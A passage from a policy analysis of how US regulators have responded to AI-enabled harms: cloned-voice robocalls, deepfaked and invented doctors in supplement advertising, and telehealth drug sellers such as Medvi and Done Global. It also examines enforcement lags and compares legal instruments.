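The usual criticism of the ruling is that people who hide their identity or call from abroad will ignore it. A scammer posing as a kidnapped grandchild is already committing a serious crime and is unlikely to worry about consent rules. The New Hampshire case supports this criticism, even though the FCC identified Kramer within 17 days. It could do so because he lived in the United States and hired American companies that kept records and answered subpoenas. He then admitted everything, and the government still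 had not collected its fine. A caller overseas would be harder to find and much harder to sue.

The FCC also aimed the ruling at businesses, saying it wanted to stop "unscrupulous businesses" from exploiting any apparent ambiguity in its rules. A company that uses an AI sales agent has an address and assets, and Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers warned such companies that customers could sue them as a group for up to $1,500 a call, or about $14.4 million for 9,581 calls. The ruling also makes cases easier to bring, because a state attorney general can win by showing that the caller used an artificial voice without consent, without having to prove fraud. These are good reasons to expect fewer unwanted AI calls from legitimate companies, but they do not apply to the scams that had prompted the FTC's warning.

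In its statement *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen welcomes the ruling but objects that it would not solve the problem of fake election calls, because the TCPA's ban on artificial voices generally does not apply to non-commercial calls or to nonprofits. This is largely right about calls to home landlines. But the TCPA requires consent for any non-emergency call to a cell phone that uses an artificial voice, and the FCC fined Burkman and Wohl under the same law for their election calls. The ruling therefore gives voters more protection than Public Citizen suggests.

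In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2024) defended the proposed fine as a way to deter others. A fine that the offender openly refuses to pay is a weak deterrent, though the cost of defending a criminal trial may be a stronger one. Some states are trying larger payments to call recipients. Van Zandt (2026), in *North Carolina Residents Could Collect $10,000 Per Illegal Robocall Under New Law*, reports a sum nearly seven times the federal maximum. That gives people more reason to sue a caller they can identify, but they would still have to collect the money.

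## AI-generated doctors, patients and celebrities in advertising

Regulators needed no new ruling to act against AI-generated endorsers, unlike cloned voices in robocalls, which the law clearly covered only after the FCC ruled that they count as "artificial." The FTC Act already banned deceptive endorsements, and an invented doctor cannot honestly recommend anything. Even so, as of early December 2026, neither the FTC nor any state appears to have brought a case over an AI-generated endorser. Regulators have mostly sent letters, while legislators in New York and California have passed laws that mainly require a label.

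### Three kinds of synthetic endorsement

A synthetic endorsement can use a real person copied without consent, an invented person presented as real, or an invented customer review. Protzmann (2026), in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*, calls the copy a "digital replica" and the invented person a "synthetic performer". Protzmann is a lawyer at the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's own review body.

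The FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices covers AI-generated doctors, patients and celebrities in advertising. Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, which explain how the ban applies to recommendations, an endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion and experience, and the advertiser must disclose any payment or other connection that could affect how people judge it. According to Arnold & Porter's *Influencer Marketing Under the Microscope* (2025), the preamble to the Guides applies the same rules to "virtual endorsers" as to humans. This standard is hard for advertisers to meet because a generated character has never taken the product, as an NAD vice president pointed out in MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026). The character can list a supplement's ingredients, but any claim that it lost 20 pounds is false.

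Copying a real person can also break state likeness laws. In California, a person whose face or voice appears in an advertisement without consent can sue for at least $750, plus any profits the advertiser made from it. An amendment signed in October 2025 let victims ask for an injunction. A further amendment, signed on September 30, 2026, specifies that a likeness includes a digital replica (GovBuddy, *SB 1111*, 2026). Anyone ordered by a court to take down a copy normally has two business days to do so. But the victim has to discover the copy and work out who made it, and the law exempts a platform that did not know about the misuse.

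Likeness laws do not cover invented people, because no real person's likeness is used. The general ban on deception was the main protection against misleading ads featuring them until New York's new law took effect in June 2026.

Since 2024, a federal rule has banned reviews and testimonials from people who do not exist or never used the product. The FTC can seek a fine for a knowing violation, even a company's first. The rule applies to testimonials from customers and celebrities, so an invented doctor who recommends a pill without claiming to have taken it may not be covered. If so, the FTC would have to rely on the FTC Act, under which it generally cannot fine a first offender.

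### How common the advertisements are

The best evidence on deepfakes of real doctors comes from Britain. On August 11, 2025, David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of children's public health at the University of Liverpool, learned from a colleague that he was on TikTok. Someone had altered footage of him at a conference so that he seemed to discuss "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom of menopause, and recommend a probiotic from the US company Wellness Nest. The fact-checking charity Full Fact examined the account behind the video, then searched other platforms for links to the company's website (*How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements*, 2025). The account had also posted eight fake videos of Duncan Selbie, a former head of Public Health England. Full Fact confirmed some of the fakes with the people shown in them.

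The Guardian's *AI deepfakes of real doctors spreading health misinformation on social media* (2025) reports "hundreds" of such videos, all made from real footage. Full Fact's article gives no total and says only that many of the videos look like deepfakes. It reports that the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views by the time TikTok banned the account.

TikTok first told the university that the videos broke no rules. After complaints from Taylor-Robinson and his children, it agreed that they broke the rules but only limited their reach. It banned the account after Full Fact wrote to it on September 24, at least 44 days after Taylor-Robinson found out about the videos, and blamed a moderation error for the delay.

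Wellness Nest told Full Fact that it had no connection with the accounts. But it pays affiliates, and Full Fact found a blog that explained how to earn money from the company by making deepfakes. The company did not answer when Full Fact asked whether it had ever dropped an affiliate for making them.

On July 21, 2026, the New York Times published the largest investigation so far of invented people in advertising. Its reporters reviewed hundreds of supplement advertisements with AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers, many of them apparently aimed at older women. *Your Wife Won't Recognise You* (Kaur) reproduces the Times' account of a Chinese agency with 40 employees that makes about 1,200 AI videos a day at about $10 each. The agency, which sells toys and electronics as well as supplements, supplied these figures itself. If they are roughly right, it makes more videos in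 a day than the reporters reviewed in total.

In February 2026 the non-profit Science Feedback found 18 TikTok accounts that used AI-generated doctors, some copied from real physicians. According to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*, the search took only hours, and some videos had reached 14 million views. The search shows that such accounts are easy to find, but not how many there are.

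None of these investigators drew a random sample, and only the platforms have the data for a proper count. Viewers' complaints would be as poor a guide here as they are for cloned voices. A February study in the British Journal of Psychology, mentioned in The Star's *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026), found that people overestimate their ability to recognize AI-generated faces.

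### How officials and legislators responded

| Date | Response | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | New York's governor signs a law on synthetic performers | Advertisers must label them from June 9, 2026 |
| December 17, 2025 | 35 state attorneys general write to Meta | None in law |
| December 22, 2025 | FTC sends ten warning letters about reviews | None directly |
| Late April 2026 | American Medical Association calls for new laws | None in law |
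| September 16, 2026 | California's governor signs a law on synthetic performers | Advertisers must label them, probably from January 1, 2027 |
| September 30, 2026 | California's governor signs a law on digital replicas | Clarifies an existing right to sue |

The attorneys general objected to AI-generated before-and-after pictures and to false guarantees about weight-loss products. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Bipartisan Coalition Urging Meta to Crack Down* (2025) lists Pennsylvania, North Carolina, Connecticut and Ohio as the leaders of the group. The group asked Meta to enforce its existing policies on drug and wellness advertising and, according to Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Meta* (2025), to do more to keep AI-generated weight-loss content out of advertisements. Meta could in principle remove thousands of advertisements at once, but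 Medvi's invented doctors were still widespread on its sites in April 2026. In July, the Times found misleading advertisements on Meta's sites and TikTok, which the companies removed only after its reporters asked about them.

New York's legislature passed its law on synthetic performers in June 2025, a year before advertisers had to comply. Advertisers must "conspicuously" disclose a synthetic performer or face a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law covers any advertisement that reaches New York audiences, wherever the advertiser is based, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *New York Legislation Requires Disclosure on AI-Generated Performers in Advertising*. The law exempts audio-only advertisements and those for films and other expressive works that use the same performer.

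The law applies only to an advertiser with actual knowledge that the performer is synthetic, according to Greenspoon Marder's *New York Started It, California Looks to Be Next*. A brand whose affiliates make its videos might therefore argue that it didn't know, although the affiliate who made a video could hardly make that argument.

California's law has no such condition, but it applies only if the synthetic performer is prominent, for example by demonstrating the product or reading the sales message. The law also covers voices. GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026) says the disclosure must be close to "no human performer is depicted". A platform has to remove an advertisement only after a court has ruled against the advertisement and somebody has served the platform with the order. The platform must then act as soon as "commercially reasonable and technically feasible".

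An earlier California law, AB 489, bars AI companies from using titles or phrases that imply their product has a medical license, but it concerns how they present their own technology. A bill aimed at AI-generated doctors would have required a label on any generated or altered health care provider in an advertisement for a health product, but a committee held it back on August 13, 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 1146*, 2026). The two laws that did pass cover most of what it addressed.

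The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organization, also wants stronger identity protections and rules that force platforms to remove impersonations faster. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem*) that patients might sue a doctor over advice that came only from an AI impersonation. The association therefore has a professional interest in such rules, but they would also protect patients.

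A federal challenge could still undo the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order proposing a national framework for AI, and when The Star's article appeared in March 2026 it was unclear whether that would override New York's law.

### Cases that come close

Several recent cases resemble a prosecution over an AI-generated endorser, but each concerns something else.

| Case | Date | Subject |
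|---|---|---|
| FTC against Rytr | September 2024 | An AI tool that wrote customer reviews |
| FTC against NextMed | July 2025 | A telehealth company's reviews, prices and weight-loss claims |
| FTC against Growth Cave | By December 2025 | False earnings claims, and testimonials from people who hid that they worked for the company |
| FTC's 13 "AI-washing" cases | 2024 to May 2026 | Exaggerated claims about AI products |
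| Pennsylvania against Character Technologies | May 2026 | A chatbot that posed as a doctor |
| FTC and states against Hims & Hers | July 2026 | Billing, cancellation and health data |

The count of AI-washing cases comes from DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). No case over an AI-generated endorser has come to light, though a small state settlement could have gone unnoticed.

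The closest case was the FTC's against Rytr, whose software could write a detailed customer review from very little input. One user had generated more than 83,000 reviews of moving services. In December 2025 the FTC canceled its order against the company, saying that the alleged facts did not break the law and that the order burdened AI innovation. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) notes that the complaint had not alleged that any of the reviews appeared online. It also predicts few similar reversals, because this was the only AI-related case that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against. Fake reviews are still illegal, but the decision makes the FTC less likely to act against the maker of a tool, which would leave it to pursue the people who use one.

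Pennsylvania accused Character Technologies, whose chatbots play characters, of practicing medicine without a license, according to McDermott's *Character flaw*. That legal theory fits a chatbot that talks to a patient better than a video that advertises the same pill to everyone.

In February 2026 the supplement company Humann sued its competitor Ambrosia Brands, which sells supplements under the name Rosabella. Humann alleges that Ambrosia directed and influenced hundreds of TikTok videos and advertisements featuring AI-generated "doctors", and coached creators in a private online channel. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes how one of these creators, Harry Chang, worked. He copied a script from another account, generated a woman on a stage and a second woman reacting to her, and gave the speaker an AI voice. The video drew 1.3 million views,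 and he later posted a tutorial in which he said it had made him $67,420.

Ambrosia replies that Humann has not shown that Ambrosia caused the creators' actions. That may be a good defense in court, but Rosabella's founder praised Chang at a company event and gave him a Rolex.

An agency that wanted a test case would not have had to search very hard, because Rosabella's founder and its star creator explained their methods in public videos. A common explanation for the lack of public cases is that sellers are hard to find. The Times did report that anonymous companies run many of the brands and that some operators work from abroad, including Chang, who is from New Zealand.

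The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a supplement industry group, also thinks the law is adequate. In a statement, it calls fake experts "clear violations of the law" and asks for more enforcement by the FDA and FTC (McEvoy, 2026, *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation*). The group wants to protect its industry's reputation, but it is right on this point, since the advertisements the Times described were deceptive under existing law.

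### How long an advertising case takes

The lack of public cases may also mean that regulators have not finished any yet, since investigations can take years. According to Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, the FTC's inquiry into Hims & Hers opened in October 2023, and the agency sued on July 29, 2026, about 33 months later. The company complained of a "nearly three-year investigation".

The FTC alleges that Hims & Hers charged most customers without the medical consultation it had promised and hid the button for canceling a subscription. Subscription Insider's *FTC Sues Hims & Hers Over Subscription Consent and Cancellation* (2026) dates the alleged conduct from 2019 to early 2025 and reports that the alleged sharing of health data with advertisers ended by May 2024. The FTC sued about seven years after the alleged conduct began and more than two years after the alleged data sharing ended. Its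 inquiry took up less than half of those seven years.

The FTC received the consumer groups' request about Medvi in September 2025. If it opened an inquiry that day and worked at the same pace, it would sue in about June 2028.

A case about one fake doctor should be simpler than the Hims & Hers case, which combines three separate complaints against a large company with lawyers to contest every point. Morgan Lewis' *FTC and State Enforcement Action Highlights Expanding Privacy Risks* (2026) lists nine claims under federal and state law, and five more states joined the suit in November.

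In the smaller NextMed case, the FTC accused the telehealth company of using misleading prices, fake reviews and unsupported weight-loss claims to sell its GLP-1 program. The FTC announced a $150,000 settlement in July 2025 and had made the order final by late December. The last formal step took about five months even though the company had agreed to settle.

The lack of cases so far is weak evidence that the FTC has decided to ignore synthetic endorsements. A case over a video made in the summer of 2025 would reach court in the spring of 2028 if it took as long as the Hims & Hers case. For an operator, the delay has much the same effect as being ignored, since these videos are cheap and a brand can sell for years before anybody sues.

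### Would a label have stopped these advertisements?

New York and California chose disclosure as the remedy for synthetic performers, but it fits only some of the advertisements described here.

| Advertisement | Do the two states' disclosure laws cover it? | Would a label alone make it honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered footage of Taylor-Robinson | No, because he is a recognizable person | No, he never recommended the product |
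| Rosabella's alleged AI-generated doctors | Yes | No, the medical claims would still need evidence |
| "Melanskia", an invented Amish woman who sells a supplement | Yes | Partly, but its claimed effects would still need evidence |
| Medvi's altered patient photographs | Unclear for still pictures | No, the weight loss had nothing to do with Medvi's drugs |
| A written review by an invented customer | No, because nobody performs | No, the 2024 rule bans it anyway |

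Protzmann argues that a disclosure can clarify a claim but cannot make a false one true, so a character that claims to be human remains deceptive however large the label is. Google's reply to Full Fact shows the danger of treating labels as a remedy. The charity had alerted Google to a YouTube account whose videos appeared to copy real doctors, and Google said it had added labels marking them as "altered or synthetic content". Viewers might then realize that the videos were artificial, but the doctors still appeared to recommend things they had never endorsed.

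Advertisers may also ignore the rule. TikTok already requires creators to label AI-generated content and can remove accounts without going to court, but Science Feedback found that the accounts with AI-generated doctors generally had no labels. Months after New York's law took effect, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products*, reported that weight-loss apps were advertising on TikTok with AI-generated images of crying women. Finding out how many of these advertisements broke the law would require checking each one for labels.

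Whether New York's penalties deter anyone depends on how officials count violations. If each unlabeled video is a separate violation, the $5,000 penalty for a repeat offense would be 500 times the cost of one of the Chinese agency's $10 videos, so the expected penalty would exceed that cost if the state caught more than one video in 500. If a whole campaign is one violation, the first penalty would be $1,000, about 1.5% of what Chang says he earned from a single video.

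Requiring a label would probably change the behavior of companies that are easy to identify. Josemaria Silvestrini, whose supplement is promoted by Melanskia, an AI-generated Amish woman, told the Times before the New York law took effect that he was working with his lawyers to comply. Some customers would then see that she was generated and decide not to buy. The benefit is modest, though, because Silvestrini had already been open about using AI, and the operators who copy real doctors have not.

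The European Union has a broader disclosure rule, and the two approaches leave different people out. The Institute for Health Policy and Leadership (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires people to disclose deepfakes in general. The duty falls on anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make one. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the rule's starting date.

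However, the Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events". The altered video of Taylor-Robinson clearly fits this definition, but it is debatable whether an invented doctor does. New York's law covers invented doctors but not copies of real ones. An advertiser might therefore avoid a label by using an invented doctor in the EU and a copy of a real one in New York.

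The European penalty is large enough to matter to a brand, but Taylor-Robinson's supposed recommendation would still be false. For that video, the useful remedies were an order to the person who made it and quick removal by TikTok. Of these, he got the removal, but only after at least 44 days, even though TikTok had already agreed that the video broke its rules.

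## The cases compared, and how much of the speed is due to AI

The response lags in the drug, robocall and advertising cases run from 16 days to more than 18 months. The fastest response was to the New Hampshire robocalls, even though lawyers could still dispute whether the 1991 law covered cloned voices. The slowest was to Medvi's altered patient photographs, which broke a much clearer law. A question mark in the table follows any figure that depends on an uncertain date.

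| | Copies of weight-loss drugs | Medvi's drug claims | New Hampshire robocalls | AI-generated endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of gap | Temporary exemption, then a dispute about what counts as a copy | Temporary exemption for the drugs; clear but unenforced law for the claims | Old law, unclear for cloned voices | Clear law, not enforced |
| Entry lag | Unknown; the shortages began in 2022 | 20 to 32 months (?) | 363 days (?) | None, since no event opened the gap |
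| Notice lag | Unknown | About 8 months | Less than a day | About 8 months for Medvi's altered patients (?) |
| Response lag | Unknown; the FDA answered the B12 argument 342 days after its tolerance ended | About 9 months | 16 days to an order, 18 to the ruling | About 7 months to a letter to Meta; over 18 months with no act aimed at Medvi's pictures |
| Enforcement lag | Up to 512 days (semaglutide) or 562 days (tirzepatide) | About 17 months | 16 days for the carrier, 123 for Kramer | At least 26 months and still running |
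| Exposure | About 1.5 million users, by Novo's estimate | $519 million to $562 million in sales (?) | 9,581 calls | Unknown; one fake video had over 365,000 views |
| Did the conduct stop? | No | In part; some images disappeared but sales continued | Yes, before anyone acted | No |

The 26 months start at Medvi's opening because, according to The Star, its first website already had before-and-after photographs with altered faces. The count does not end with the FDA's warning letter, because that letter concerned pictures of bottles and claims about ingredients. Both robocall figures start on the day of the calls because the FCC used rules already in force.

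Enforcement took longest where the law was clearest. No regulator's action is known to have stopped an operator in any of the four columns. The robocalls ended because Kramer had finished making them. Parduhn reported that speakers at a health conference were still arguing about compounded weight-loss drugs in November 2026.

These patterns may not hold more widely. All three cases are famous, and famous cases tend to overstate how long regulators take. The agency, kind of gap, victim and operator size also vary, and with so few cases almost any one of these could explain the differences. The FCC may have been quick because carriers keep records, or because the victim was the president. Two of the columns also describe the same company.

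### Medvi beside Hims & Hers

Hims & Hers sold the same kind of drug as Medvi with a far larger staff, so the two companies make a useful comparison.

| 2025 | Medvi | Hims & Hers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $401 million | $2.35 billion |
| Employees | 2 | 2,442 |
| Revenue per employee | About $200 million | About $960,000 |
| Customers at the end of the year | 250,000 | Over 2.5 million |
| Net profit | $65 million | $128 million |

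At the revenue per employee of Hims & Hers, Medvi would have needed about 417 people. That is a rough upper limit on the number of jobs AI could have replaced. The real number is probably much lower, because people at Medvi's suppliers did many of those jobs.

Medvi's spending supports the same conclusion. It paid out about $336 million in 2025, and The Star lists the telehealth platforms' fees first, then marketing, then software. If AI had replaced 415 people who each cost $100,000 a year, it would have saved about $42 million, or a tenth of sales. That is a lot for a small company, but only an eighth of what Medvi paid out.

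A company with a larger staff could also grow quickly in this market. Hims & Hers reported that its revenue rose 59% in 2025. That is an increase of about $870 million, more than twice Medvi's total sales, though some of it came from products other than weight-loss drugs.

The sellers most like Medvi are the many storefronts that buy from the same suppliers. They could get the same doctors and pharmacies and buy the same AI tools. None is known to have matched Medvi's sales, though private companies rarely publish theirs. If AI and OpenLoop were enough to reach those sales, many of these storefronts should have done so. Kobie Fuller, an investor who has advised Gallagher, told the Times that Gallagher knows marketing as well as AI. His marketing knowledge may matter more.

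A seller did not need Medvi's reputation for AI to attract the FDA's attention. Moon, Alkire and Close list the companies that received letters in the same batch, including SkinnyRx, Strut Health and Good Girl. Apart from the names, the opening of FDA's *Kin Meds* (2026) matches the letter to Viv Health almost word for word.

### What AI replaced at Medvi

| Work | AI's part | Who else did it |
|---|---|---|
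| Website code and text | Most of it at the start | Two contract engineers, later |
| Pictures and videos for advertisements | Much of it | Affiliates and media agencies |
| Customer service | Most of it at the start | Gallagher, then CareValidate and OpenLoop |
| Accounting | Some at the start | An accounting firm |
| Prescribing, dispensing and shipping | None known | Doctors and pharmacies that the two platforms supplied |
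| Finding customers | Some, through cheap advertisements | Affiliates such as The Offer |
| Creating demand | None | High prices for the branded drugs, the shortages, and companies that were already selling copies |

AI mostly saved time before the company opened and while it was small, but that time could still have been valuable. If Gallagher had needed six months instead of two to build the business without AI, the FDA's letter to Medvi would probably have carried the same date, because the agency reviewed sellers' websites as a group in December 2025. If Medvi's sales had grown by equal monthly steps but started four months later, it would have sold about $268 million by the date of the letter instead of $519 million. On these assumptions, AI would account for nearly half of the sales before the warning, although it did nothing to create the demand. The result depends heavily on the four-month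 delay, which is a guess. Gallagher might have hired a web designer and lost only a few weeks.

AI's part was larger in the other two cases. Kramer paid $150 for a voice that took 76 minutes to make, and a human impressionist might have charged more and told people about the job afterwards. But ordinary robocalling technology placed the 9,581 calls in an hour. In advertising, the Chinese agency's figures imply 30 videos a day per employee. No company could film that many real actors at $10 a video, and copying a real doctor's face and voice is hard without AI.

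### Done Global, which grew without generative AI

Done Global, a California company, sold prescriptions for Adderall and other stimulants by subscription. Before the pandemic, US doctors generally had to see patients in person before prescribing such drugs online. Federal officials suspended that requirement in March 2020, and Done used the suspension to build a national business.

IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced to 72 months* (2026) describes how Done worked. The company spent more than $40 million on social media advertisements that led people to believe they had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Customers paid a monthly fee and had a first appointment capped at half the usual length. Done pressed its clinicians to diagnose ADHD and prescribe stimulants, and it fired or refused to hire those who would not do so. After the diagnosis,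 an "auto-refill" feature generated a message that the patient wanted more pills, and a clinician signed the prescription. Some clinicians signed one every 30 seconds and earned up to $60,000 a month.

Some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Refills continued while patients were in psychiatric hospitals against their will, and after some had died. Three mothers testified that they had tried to warn Done about their children. David Brody, the clinical president, signed prescriptions for 394,324 pills for 6,559 people he had never evaluated, about 60 pills each.

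Done distributed more than 37 million pills, and insurers paid about $12.3 million on false claims. The Department of Justice's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted*, which announces later charges against the companies themselves, alleges over 40 million pills and more than $100 million in revenue.

Done automated its refills with ordinary software and had largely stopped growing before generative AI became widely available. According to *Done Global*, an encyclopedia article, Walmart and CVS had stopped filling Done's prescriptions for controlled drugs by May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Founder Ruthia He responded by setting up a second company, Mindful Mental Wellness, to get around the blocks.

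The same article mentions an internal report from 2021 about pressure on clinicians. Journalists began covering the story in 2022. The Justice Department brought charges after a two-year investigation, so it must have started investigating at about the time the pharmacies pulled out. Ruthia He obstructed the investigation by moving operations to China, telling staff to use encrypted messaging apps, and deleting documents. In February 2023 agents intercepted her on her way to a flight to Hong Kong, and she surrendered her passport.

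Federal authorities arrested Ruthia He and Brody on June 13, 2024 (McLaughlin 2024, *California Telehealth Providers Arrested in Alleged $100 Million Fraud Scheme*). A San Francisco jury convicted both in November 2025 of distributing controlled drugs and conspiring to commit health care fraud, and also convicted Ruthia He of conspiring to obstruct justice (Fierce Healthcare, *Founder of telehealth startup Done sentenced to six years in prison*). On July 7, 2026, a judge sentenced her to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each $1 million.

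Done's launch date is uncertain, but it was operating by 2021. Its lags can therefore be set beside Medvi's only as ranges:

| | Done Global | Medvi |
|---|---|---|
| Entry lag | At most 21 months (?) | 20 to 32 months (?) |
| Notice lag | Up to 26 months (?) | About 8 months |
| Response lag, to the first known official act | About 9 months (?), to the airport interception | About 9 months, to the warning letter |
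| Enforcement lag | 29 to 51 months (?), to the arrests | About 17 months, to the warning letter |

The response lags are similar, but the enforcement lags differ because an arrest takes far more evidence than a warning letter. A fairer comparison is how long each company went without any binding government action. Done's executives were arrested about 25 months after the pharmacies stopped filling its prescriptions. Medvi has gone about 18 months since its first bad press without a known order from a regulator. At Done's pace, an order would come in the middle of 2027. Nobody has charged Medvi with a crime, and its conduct may never lead to a charge.

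On this evidence, regulators were about as slow to respond to Done, which used no generative AI, as to Medvi, which used a great deal. Medvi took in far more money, $401 million in a single year against about $100 million in total for Done. But Medvi's price included the drug, while Done's customers or their insurers paid the pharmacy separately, so the difference in growth is smaller than it looks.

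### Slow procedures, or too few people and too little will

Some of the delay occurs because agencies have to gather evidence and follow procedures that operators can ignore. The Done investigation involved four federal agencies and a founder who destroyed documents, and it would probably have taken a long time under any administration.

Procedure does not explain the slow start on drug advertising. In September 2025 the FDA admitted it had been "increasingly lax" for decades. It used to send more than a hundred warning letters a year about such advertising, but it sent one to drug companies in 2023 and none in 2024. The agency's new leaders had a reason to make their predecessors look bad, but outside lawyers describe the same decline. Hall Render's *The Calm Before the Storm* (2025) counts only five enforcement letters of any kind from the FDA's drug promotion office in those two years.

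The office then lost most of its staff and leaders in layoffs on April 1, 2025. The FDA began its crackdown five months later. It sent five letters about drug promotion between January 1 and September 8, and the total reached 60 by September 25, according to ProPharma's *FDA's Crackdown on Drug Advertising*. So a smaller staff sent many more letters once the agency's leaders wanted them.

The number of letters makes the FDA's response look larger than it was, though. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters* (2025) reports that 40 of the letters concerned only 29 drugs, and that officials appear to have signed all 40 within 15 minutes. The agency also sent a general warning to every company that holds a drug approval. In *FDA’s Crackdown on Deceptive Ads*, Levy (2025) doubted that those companies were responsible for the advertisements the FDA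 objected to.

Sending letters takes few people, but inspections and lawsuits take many. The agencies that would have to carry them out have shrunk:

- The FDA lost about 21% of its workforce, or more than 4,400 people, between September 2024 and January 2026, according to MedTech Dive. It had 16,602 employees left in February 2026 (FoodNavigator-USA's *Trump purge at FDA and USDA triggers food safety ‘brain drain’* (2026)).
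- The FTC had 1,221 full-time employees in May 2025, after 94 had left that year, as Godoy reported for Reuters. USAFacts, which compiles government data, puts the number at about 1,000 a year later.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in 2025 that the agency could do its work with 1,100 people because it had shifted its priorities away from writing rules. The FTC's 2026 budget request asked for that many staff and $42.1 million less funding. A year later the agency asked for 1,183 positions, which suggests that 1,100 was somewhat low. The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*), and a lawyer quoted in that article doubted that the shortage would end soon.

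Lack of will better explains the years when the FDA sent almost no letters about drug advertising, since it had more staff then. Lack of staff is a plausible reason why so few cases have gone further since. The 308 days between the Empower inspection and the letter that followed fit this explanation. The FTC's inquiry into Hims & Hers fits it less well, because the inquiry began in October 2023, long before the cuts, and the FTC still took 33 months to sue.

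Political will can also disappear when officials leave. Marty Makary, who led the crackdown as FDA commissioner, has resigned, and Heidi Overton, the nominee to replace him, was still waiting for confirmation in November 2026. The crackdown has continued without him so far, with the FDA sending the Empower letter in September.

Makary's response to the Hims & Hers pill shows how much attention from senior officials can speed up a regulator's response. *The Government's Warning Shot?* (Palmer and Koblitz, 2026) describes his public threat and the Justice Department's involvement soon after the company promoted the pill. The FDA also sent Hims & Hers its first warning letter 164 days before it sent Medvi's. Hims & Hers was much better known, and a company's prominence seems to matter more to regulators than whether it runs on AI.

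### Regulators' own use of AI

Regulators can use AI to look for the thousands of advertisements that operators can produce with it. The FDA said in September 2025 that it was already using AI and other tools to monitor drug advertising. AgencyIQ's *In a major shift, FDA unveils ‘crackdown’ on DTC drug advertising* found no further information about the tools in the announcement, though the FDA did say that it planned to watch AI-generated health content and chatbots. Mondaq's *HHS and FDA Attempt to Crackdown on Deceptive DTC Rx Drug Advertising* noted that the agency had turned to AI elsewhere to make up for lost staff. Levy asked whether software was really supposed to replace employees who had reviewed drug promotion for years.

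GRIP's *FDA issues warnings to 30 telehealth companies over marketing violations* describes the February 2026 letters as a shift from waiting for complaints to looking for violations. That seems right, since the FDA reviewed many companies' websites in the same month, but a few employees with a list of websites could have done this without AI.

The FDA reviewed the sites in the February batch in December 2025 and sent the letters 51 to 81 days later. For the June batch, FDA's *FITISH* (2026) cites a review in March and is dated June 8, a gap of 69 to 99 days. Both gaps are shorter than the 124-day average Li and Gibbs found after inspections, but reading a website is easier than inspecting a factory. The second batch probably took longer than the first, but the ranges overlap.

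AI would be more likely to shorten the notice lag, since its main use is finding violations, but there is no public evidence that it has. Futurism published its report on Medvi seven months before the FDA reviewed the company's site, and reporters found the fake doctors through Meta's public ad library. The FDA could settle the question by publishing the date its software first flagged each company that later received a letter.

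## Choosing a fast legal instrument: interim guidance, rulings and emergency rules

Finding violations sooner helps only if the agency can act on them quickly. US regulators have seven main instruments, and the quickest have no legal force.

| Instrument | Steps | Speed in known cases | Binding force | How it can fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public alert | Staff write and post it | 1 day (Hims & Hers pill); 15 days (cloned-voice scams) | None | The agency withdraws it |
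| Warning letter | Staff review the conduct and write to the company | 51 to 99 days after a website review; 124 days on average after an inspection | None | The agency closes the matter |
| Guidance | The agency posts its reading, sometimes after a draft and comments | 397 days from draft to final for the FDA's 2025 policy on bulk ingredients | None | The agency revises it, or a court reads the law differently |
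| Declaratory ruling | The agency decides how existing law applies, often after an inquiry | 84 days from inquiry to ruling (AI voices) | Guides the agency's own enforcement; judges decide for themselves | An appeals court sets it aside, or a trial judge disagrees |
| Interim final rule | The agency gives its reasons for skipping comment, publishes the rule, then takes comments | 61 to 90 days after an emergency declaration, in one 2020 case | Full force of law | A court rejects the reasons, or Congress disapproves the rule |
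| Ordinary rule | Proposal, comments, final rule, then usually a wait of 30 or 60 days | Median of 401 days from proposal; 2.5 to 4 years with preparation | Full force of law | A court or Congress strikes it down, or the agency writes a new rule |
| Statute | Both houses pass it and the president signs | 11 years to repair the compounding law | Full force of law | A court finds it unconstitutional, or lawmakers change it |

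A company generally cannot contest a warning letter in court. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the FDA's letters are not reviewable because they do not settle anybody's legal rights. The agency therefore takes little legal risk when it sends one, but the company can also ignore it with little immediate risk.

Federal agencies can issue guidance and rulings faster than rules because the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires public comment when an agency creates new duties, but not when it explains what existing law means.

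Estimates of how long an ordinary rule takes differ mostly because they start counting at different points. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* counts from the first published notice and finds a median of 401 days, with 46% of rules finished within a year. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) describes a Public Citizen study that counts from when an agency first lists a rule among its plans. That study found an average of about 2.5 years for economically significant rules, and more than four years if the agency first asked the public for ideas. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 16 rules, which took about four years on average and nearly 14 at the longest. The longer counts are more realistic for an operator already selling something, because sales continue while officials write the proposal.

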